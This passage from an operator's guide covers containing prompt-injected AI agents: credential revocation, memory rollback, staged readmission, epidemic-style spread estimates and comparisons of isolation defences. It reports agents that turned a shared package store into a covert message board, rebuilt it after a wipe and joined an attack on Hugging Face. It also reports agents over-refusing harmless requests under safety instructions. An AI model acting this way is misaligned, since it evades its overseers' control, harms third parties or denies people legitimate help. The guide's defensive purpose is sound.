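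Credentials include the Discord token, email passwords and keys for paid services. The operator has to revoke them at the service that issued them, because deleting them from the machine doesn't help if the agent has already posted or copied them. If several agents share a key, revoking it also cuts off access for the agents that are working properly, which is a good reason to give each agent its own key.

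Removing only the place where agents communicate can do little to isolate them, as an incident in July 2026 showed. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during cybersecurity evaluations, used credentials they legitimately held to turn a shared store of software packages into a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but nobody grasped its significance and the run continued. After the experiments were halted and the store was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

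### Inspecting and restoring memory

Before changing anything, the operator should copy the agent's memory, conversation history and logs to a place the agent can't write to. Cleaning up first would destroy the evidence of how the injected text got in and which notes it affected.

The operator can then delete the bad notes or restore a copy from before the first hostile message. Deleting keeps the useful notes, but the operator has to recognise every bad one. Restoring is safer if the operator has dated the first hostile message correctly, but the agent loses everything it has learned since the copy was made. With daily backups and a problem that went unnoticed for three days, it could lose up to four days of notes.

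Marking a record as withdrawn may not stop agents from using it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents that had decoy tools and a memory containing both a revoked permissive policy and the current prohibition. In 62 runs, the first agent followed the old policy, chose a dangerous action and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent with access to the journal was then asked an ordinary question about the work. It repeated the dangerous decision in 42 of the 62 runs without retrieving the old policy. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13. An operator who removes a hostile note should therefore also search for later notes that rely on it.

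Jing and colleagues note that rollback is much more difficult once a problem involves shared memory and the connections between agents. If three agents write to one file, restoring yesterday's copy to undo one agent's changes also erases what the other two have written since.

### Readmission in stages

The agent should come back with new credentials and fewer rights than before:

1. On a copy with no real tools, replay the message that caused the incident, then give the agent some normal work.
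2. Let the agent talk to the operator only.
3. Admit one partner, with read-only tools and a low rate limit.
4. Restore the remaining partners, tools and timers one at a time.

*SoK* recommends keeping such a replay as a permanent test, but one clean replay proves little. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calculates that after 20 harmless runs out of 20, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If an infected agent would misbehave in one turn out of 20, the operator needs about 60 clean turns to bring the chance of missing the infection below 5 per cent.

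Doing nothing also doesn't count as recovery. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a DeepSeek model caused no harm in 60 runs after reading part of a harmful work history, but it never completed the task safely. 22 runs timed out and the other 38 ended without a resolution. An agent should therefore finish ordinary tasks correctly before it moves to the next stage.

### How fast isolation has to be

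When an operator runs many agents, one infected agent can infect others before anyone notices. The standard epidemic model gives a rough estimate of how quickly the operator has to act.

Suppose each infected agent infects b others per hour, and infected agents recover by themselves at rate g. An agent then stays infected for 1/g hours on average and infects

b/g

others. With b = 0.4 and g = 0.1 per hour, an infection lasts 10 hours and produces 4 more. Each of those produces another 4, so the infection spreads, just as a reply loop grows when m is above 1.

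If the operator also isolates infected agents at rate q, agents stop spreading the infection at the combined rate g + q, and each infects only

b/(g + q)

others. Isolating agents after two hours on average means q = 0.5, which gives 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. The spread then dies out after reaching about three agents on average, including the first. Isolation has to be faster than b − g = 0.3 per hour, so in this example the operator can take up to 3 hours and 20 minutes on average.

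Agents that exchange messages every few seconds could infect each other much faster. If b were 0.4 per minute, the operator would have about two and a half minutes, too little time for a person to read the logs and decide whether to isolate an agent.

The calculation assumes that the operator eventually finds every infected agent. Suppose the operator finds only 80 per cent of them, and the rest stay active until they recover. At the original rates, the average becomes

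0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 4 ≈ 1.33,

and the infection spreads again. The operator has to find more than 90 per cent to stop it. Even if isolation were instant, finding fewer than 75 per cent would not be enough, so past a certain point better detection is worth more than a faster response.

### Where real agents differ from the model

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent adapted this kind of model to AI agents in September 2026. They did not measure b or g in a working network, but several of their points show why the simple version can mislead an operator.

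The basic model treats all agents alike. Suppose instead that an infected news agent, which many others read, infects 6 customer agents, and that each of those infects 0.25 news agents on average. Each infected news agent then leads to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 more, so the infection spreads even though a typical customer agent infects almost no others. Cutting off news agents twice as fast would halve the number of customer agents each one infects to 3. Each infected news agent would then lead to only 0.75 more, and the infection would die out. An operator should therefore know in advance which agents the others read most.

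Recovery also doesn't make an agent immune, so a reset agent that rereads the same post can be infected again within minutes. Wu and colleagues track each session separately because two sessions of the same agent can be in different states. For example, resetting the Discord session would not clear an infection in the heartbeat session.

New infections can start without any contact. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting an unsafe strategy by itself at each decision, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 independent decisions. Isolation can keep each outbreak small, but it can't prevent new ones from starting this way. Agents with the same model and instructions may also fail together, which can look like an infection even if none of them has read another's messages.

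The operator may not know all the routes between agents. Wu and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, to start two containers (closed-off environments) with the default settings. The containers shared no folders, but Wu and colleagues could still pass fresh text from one to the other over the network. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. An operator can run the same test by putting a random word where one agent can write and checking whether another can read it.

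The rate b depends heavily on how a message arrives. In 20 test scenarios, Wu and colleagues presented four models with an unfinished harmful task as their own earlier work and told them to continue it. The models carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found it hard to keep a message spreading on their copy of Moltbook. A post from a stranger is probably much less infectious than a work history handed over by a trusted colleague's agent, so the danger may be greatest among an operator's own agents.

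### Finding and cutting off bad agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic isolation in groups of agents that discussed a question over several rounds. After each round, a neural network examines what each agent has said and to whom, and estimates which ones are under attack. G-Safeguard then cuts the suspected agents' outgoing links, so they can receive messages but not send them.

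The researchers tried three kinds of attack. Some agents had instructions to argue for wrong answers, some had false material in their memory, and some received harmful instructions through a tool. They mainly measured the share of agents that gave wrong answers or behaved harmfully.

They trained the detector on groups of 8 agents and then used it on larger ones without retraining. After three rounds, the results were:

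| Agents | Misbehaving without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The results were less consistent in the main tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard increased the share of agents that misbehaved under tool attacks in all four network shapes, though sometimes only slightly. In a chain, the share rose from 20.8 to 29.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector finds an attacker.

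*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from the healthy agents they have misled. It replaces an attacker with a copy of a healthy agent, and has a language model rewrite a misled agent's replies to remove the harmful content. It also assumes that every misled agent is next to an attacker or another misled agent, so if an agent flagged as misled has no such neighbour, either the flag is a false alarm or the detector has missed a neighbour.

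The researchers compared INFA-Guard with several other defences, including G-Safeguard and AgentXposed-Kick, which questions agents and removes suspects from the group completely. With GPT-4o-mini, these were the shares of misbehaving agents after three rounds:

| Attack | No defence | AgentXposed-Kick | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 59.3% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
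| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 41.0% | 40.7% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Wrong answers, school mathematics | 18.0% | 35.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmful tool instructions | 67.5% | 50.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

AgentXposed-Kick used the harshest form of isolation and did much worse than the other two. On mathematics it did worse than no defence, possibly because it removed agents that had the right answer. INFA-Guard did not always do best. With the model Qwen3, a defence called AgentSafe held tool attacks to 0.3 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for INFA-Guard.

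In larger groups, INFA-Guard reduced the share from 20.9 to 9.1 per cent with 20 agents and from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent with 50. These figures aren't comparable with G-Safeguard's because the two teams used different set-ups.

An operator on Discord or Moltbook has much less information and control than these researchers had. The researchers could read every message, knew which agents were connected and controlled all of them. On an open platform, the operator sees only some of the messages and can't cut the link between two other companies' bots or replace the courier's bot with a healthy copy. The owner of a bad agent can also return with a new account, which couldn't happen in the tests because the groups had a fixed membership. Most of the tests also had correct answers, which made wrong ones easy to spot. INFA-Guard needs labelled training data and at least one round of conversation before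 it can identify any agent. Both systems are therefore better suited to a company's own team of agents than to strangers' accounts.

### What isolation costs

Zhan and colleagues measured how much useful work different forms of isolation destroy. They gave teams of seven agents tasks that depended on each other, introduced a fault and raised a correct alarm. A run counted as clean if no faulty action, such as a wrong command to a device, reached the outside world after the alarm. They ran each method 54 times.

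| Response to the alarm | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task that comes after the faulty one | 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, stopping everything that read the faulty data | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking only the dangerous actions | 54 | 100% |

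Cutting off the source of faulty data usually failed because other agents had already read the data. Airlock avoids this problem by recording what each agent reads, so it can trace where the fault spread. When the fault had spread widely, stopping everything that had read the faulty data preserved only 54 per cent of the healthy work, while blocking only the dangerous actions preserved all of it.

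In the smart-home version of the test, a false calendar entry misled agents that controlled the lamps in several rooms. Both versions of Airlock prevented every wrong command after the alarm. The stricter one also stopped the assistant from answering any of the users' six questions. The selective one let it answer five correctly, all but the one about the false entry.

The researchers tested their own system, and the comparison used an alarm that was always right. Airlock also requires every message and action to pass through its software, and an operator can't impose that on another company's bot. When the researchers overloaded the program that collects the records, only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Operators can still copy the main idea by revoking the refund tool first and leaving the agent able to answer questions, if a wrong answer would do little harm.

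#### The multi-agent security tax

Making agents more suspicious is an alternative to isolating them, but it also has a drawback. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a message designed to make the group mix chemicals that explode, and counted how often the group avoided an explosion. In a separate test, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

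The researchers compared two kinds of defence. One was a general safety instruction. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the active version of each, the agent also acts to stop the malicious request from spreading, for instance by warning others. The averages across five OpenAI models were:

| Defence | No explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
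|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented about half of the explosions but made agents refuse many reasonable requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion with either instruction, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the passive one and 16.7 per cent with the active one. With GPT-3.5, the instructions made explosions more common. On average, the vaccines barely reduced agents' acceptance of harmless requests, so the "tax" in the title isn't inevitable.

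An operator who adds a warning like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues found so effective should therefore check whether the agent still answers ordinary questions from partners. All five models are now old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't test isolation. Full isolation blocks every request, not just the ones a suspicious agent would refuse, so it reduces cooperation more, but the loss need last only as long as the incident.

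### False alarms and the power to isolate

Repeated checks produce false alarms even when each check is accurate. Suppose a detector examines a healthy agent every half hour and wrongly flags it 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.99^48 ≈ 38%.

Requiring two flags in a row would reduce this to about 0.5 per cent if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since whatever looked suspicious at noon will often still be there at half past twelve. It would also delay the isolation of an infected agent by half an hour. A better compromise is to respond to the first flag with a mild restriction, such as holding outgoing messages or revoking the refund tool, and to reserve full isolation for a second flag or a person's decision.

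The agent itself is a poor choice to hold this power. *AIR* (2026) describes a system in which the agent checks for incidents after every step. When it finds one, it repairs the damage, abandons the task and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. This is fast and may work well for accidents, such as deleting the wrong file. But a prompt injection that controls the agent could also make it conclude that nothing is wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the monitor's logs and its power to intervene outside the monitored agent's control.

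Other agents shouldn't have sole power to isolate the operator's agent either. If any partner's complaint were enough, an attacker could silence the agent by complaining or by infecting a partner. Partners' warnings are still useful as a reason to check the log.

A separate program can safely impose a temporary hold, because a mistake only causes some delay. A person should decide when to lift the isolation and whether to do anything that can't be undone, such as wiping memory. Yang similarly lets a reduction in an agent's autonomy take effect at once but requires the owner's approval for an increase. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company security system, covering both staff and agents, that lets some users regain access by passing a check. In other cases the security team has to lift the restriction, and may first interview the user and their manager.

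An automatic hold only works if somebody is available to respond. A hold at two in the morning could leave customers without answers until the office opens, so the program should alert a named person who has the authority to lift it and knows how. That person must be able to reach the controls without going through the agent, and should practise with a harmless test before a real incident.
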